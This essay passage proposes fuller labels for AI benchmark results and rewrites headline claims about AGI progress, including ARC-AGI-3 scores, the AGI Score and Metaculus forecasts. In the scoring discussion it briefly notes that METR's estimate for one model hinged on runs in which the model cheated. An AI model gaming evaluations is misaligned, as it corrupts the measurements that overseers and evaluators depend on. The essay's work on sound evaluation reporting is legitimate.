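Governments have begun to write some of this into guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft on benchmark testing in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft recommends that evaluators document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the thing of interest directly or by proxy. The draft also recommends that they report uncertainty and avoid generalising beyond what the benchmark covers.

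The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has also published joint advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can later claim. It also asks them to acknowledge what the test excludes, and warns that automatic marking can lead them to favour abilities that a machine can easily score.

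The network's advice does not cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents, though the network says many of its practices also apply to agent tests. ARC-AGI-3, METR's time horizons and the Remote Labor Index are all tests of agents, so the best-known measures of progress towards AGI fall largely outside the advice.

### A label, field by field

A label for a result needs to state the rules of the target, the system tested, and the conclusions that follow from the result. The table shows such a label for Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3.

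| Field | Why readers need it | Entry for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Literal name | Many people see nothing else | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar turn-based games |
| Who set the target, and why | A test made for one purpose may be wrong for another | ARC Prize, to measure the gap between AI and human learning |
| Version and date | Tasks, rules and models change | ARC-AGI-3, with the scoring rules of April 2026; tested by September 2026 |
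| Model and harness | The same model can get very different scores | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved between moves |
| Tasks | They limit what the score can be evidence of | 55 hidden games with no instructions and with fixed rules and goals |
| Human baseline | "Human level" depends on which humans | Median number of actions among paid members of the public who finished each level |
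| Scoring and aggregation | Another formula could reverse the verdict | Efficiency squared for each level, with more weight on later levels, then a plain average over games |
| Uncertainty and ceiling | Small differences may be noise, and scores near the top hide large ones | 96.7 to 99.9 across six effort settings; the scale effectively ends at 100 |
| Who ran the test | The tester may gain from the result | ARC Prize |
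| Conclusions | Readers will otherwise draw their own | Supports efficient learning of games like these; does not establish lasting memory, success at open-ended work or AGI |

The literal name should let someone new to the measure guess roughly what the tasks are. "Efficiency at learning unfamiliar turn-based games" is clumsy, but readers wouldn't mistake it for a measure of everything people can do.

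Settings belong in the label because they can matter as much as the choice of model. ARC Prize reports that with the harness that keeps only a model's own notes, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 depending on its reasoning effort. "Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could therefore be anything from 17.5 to 99.9. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own code. It describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such help.

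The scoring field should give the formula and the rules for handling awkward cases. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. A label that gave either number without saying how those runs were counted would be misleading.

A label should specify whether its margin of error is for accuracy on the questions asked or on the larger set they were drawn from. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80 per cent. But if they are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error for the larger set is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so its accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that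 common ways of reporting results conflate different notions of performance.

No margin of error covers every source of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues list three: poorly made tasks, variation when a system repeats a task, and doubt about whether the tasks isolate the ability in question. More runs reduce only the uncertainty from repetition. If a test of "reasoning" actually measures eyesight, repeating it gives a more precise measurement of eyesight.

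Who runs a test matters even if nobody cheats, because the tester can decide how many settings to try and which result to publish. An outside tester can also keep the tasks hidden from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a government programme that does this, starting with models that process both images and text.

### Three claims rewritten

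**"GPT-5 is 57 per cent of the way to AGI."** Some versions of this claim use the earlier total of 58. Hendrycks and colleagues partly invite the reading themselves, since their abstract presents the scores as measuring "the substantial gap remaining before AGI". A more accurate version would be:

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on a set of cognitive tests that thirty-three researchers proposed as a target for AGI. It scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

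A share of the points would be a share of the distance to the target only if every point represented the same amount of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to favour breadth, not because they had found that a point for memory represented as much progress as a point for mathematics. The scale also has no true zero. A model that scores just below the human median on a Raven's test gets no points for it, the same as a model that can't solve any of the puzzles.

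Points don't measure effort either. A traveller can pack 57 of the 100 things on a list in ten minutes, then have to wait six weeks for a passport. It would be odd to call the preparations 57 per cent complete, especially if the trip is impossible without the passport.

The score is also a poor guide to how long the remaining progress will take. It rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, which would put AGI in early 2029. But 23 of the remaining points are in long-term storage, retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 had gained nothing over GPT-4, so extending the trend in those three domains gives no date. A new method that gave models lasting memory, however, could add up to ten points in a single release.

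**"Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3."** This is true, but a reader who knows only the name could take it to mean that Astra is 99.9 per cent of an AGI, or that it beat 99.9 per cent of people. A better version would be:

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 out of 100 for finishing unfamiliar games in few moves, using software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Its best score was 62.7 when it could keep only its own notes.

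ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels each one. This solves much of the problem for people who visit its leaderboard, but doesn't help people who read only the larger number in a headline.

**"Metaculus predicts AGI by 2030."** Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and they were answering a question with particular conditions. The claim could become:

In 2026, Metaculus users estimated a 50% chance that by November 2030 a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car and pass two sets of written tests.

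"Predicts" suggests that the forecasters expected the event by that date, but they thought it equally likely to come later. If there is room for another sentence, it should give the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which was March 2028 to October 2036. The date of the forecast is just as important, because the median has shifted by about two years more than once.

### Will anyone read the label?

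A reasonable objection is that hardly anyone will read ten fields to understand one number. Researchers could easily make this worse by adding more fields. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies of AI evaluation, which is too many to apply to a news story.

But different readers need different amounts of detail. An engineer comparing two models needs the harness and the scoring rule. An insurer or a minister may need only the conclusion and its main limitation. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a small organisation, urged NIST to take account of such non-technical readers, because insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on test results. The full label can sit on the page that reports a result, while everyone who repeats the result uses a single sentence:

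> In [month and year], [system], using [setup], scored [result] on [plain description of the tasks]. [Organisation] uses this test to track progress towards AGI, but the test leaves out [the most important omission].

This sentence contains enough information to answer the questions in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. They are what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A minister who hears that GPT-5 is "halfway to AGI" could see from the sentence that the test was a set of cognitive tasks and that GPT-5 scored zero for lasting memory.

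The weak point is the stated omission, because a company could choose a harmless one. It might disclose that its test leaves out the sense of smell but not that it leaves out memory. The designers of a test should write that part before they see any scores, in line with the international network's advice to settle the definition in advance. The sentence also leaves out the margin of error and the human baseline. That is acceptable in a newspaper, but someone choosing between two models with similar scores needs both.

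### Does "AGI" belong in the name?

Headlines often have room for a measure's name but not for an explanation, so the name has to be reasonably accurate by itself. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates a broad background concept, a precise version of it, the instrument that measures that version, and the individual measurements. For the AGI Score, these four levels are general intelligence, the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, the battery of tests, and GPT-5's results. This distinction explains why "AGI" is risky in a headline. The name attaches general intelligence directly to GPT-5's results and leaves out the choices of which abilities to count and how to test them.

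*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a related objection from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who find a test that doesn't measure what it claims to measure especially troubling when it is presented as a measure of general abilities. Putting "AGI" in a test's name comes close to presenting it that way, and people repeat names without the accompanying disclaimers. ARC Prize has had to explain that a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't make Astra an AGI, which would have been less necessary if the name had described the games.

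There is also a case for keeping the term. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a score of 100 signifies AGI, and the name makes that proposal easy to find and criticise. If they had called it the "Ten-Domain Battery", companies could still have cited a high score as proof of AGI, and fewer people would have recognised it as a rival to other definitions. Bland names could also lead to more jangle, with nobody realising that a dozen targets for AGI are about the same idea.

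The label's second field can address most of these concerns, since it identifies who set the target and why. The description "a cognitive battery proposed as a target for AGI" gives critics as much to argue with as the name "AGI Score" does, without implying that the number is an amount of AGI. New measures should therefore have literal names and mention AGI in their descriptions.

Renaming an established test would make old and new results seem to come from different tests. People have already cited results under the name ARC-AGI-3, so ARC Prize could keep that name and add a subtitle such as "efficiency at learning new games". The AGI Score has only two published results, so it would be much easier to rename.
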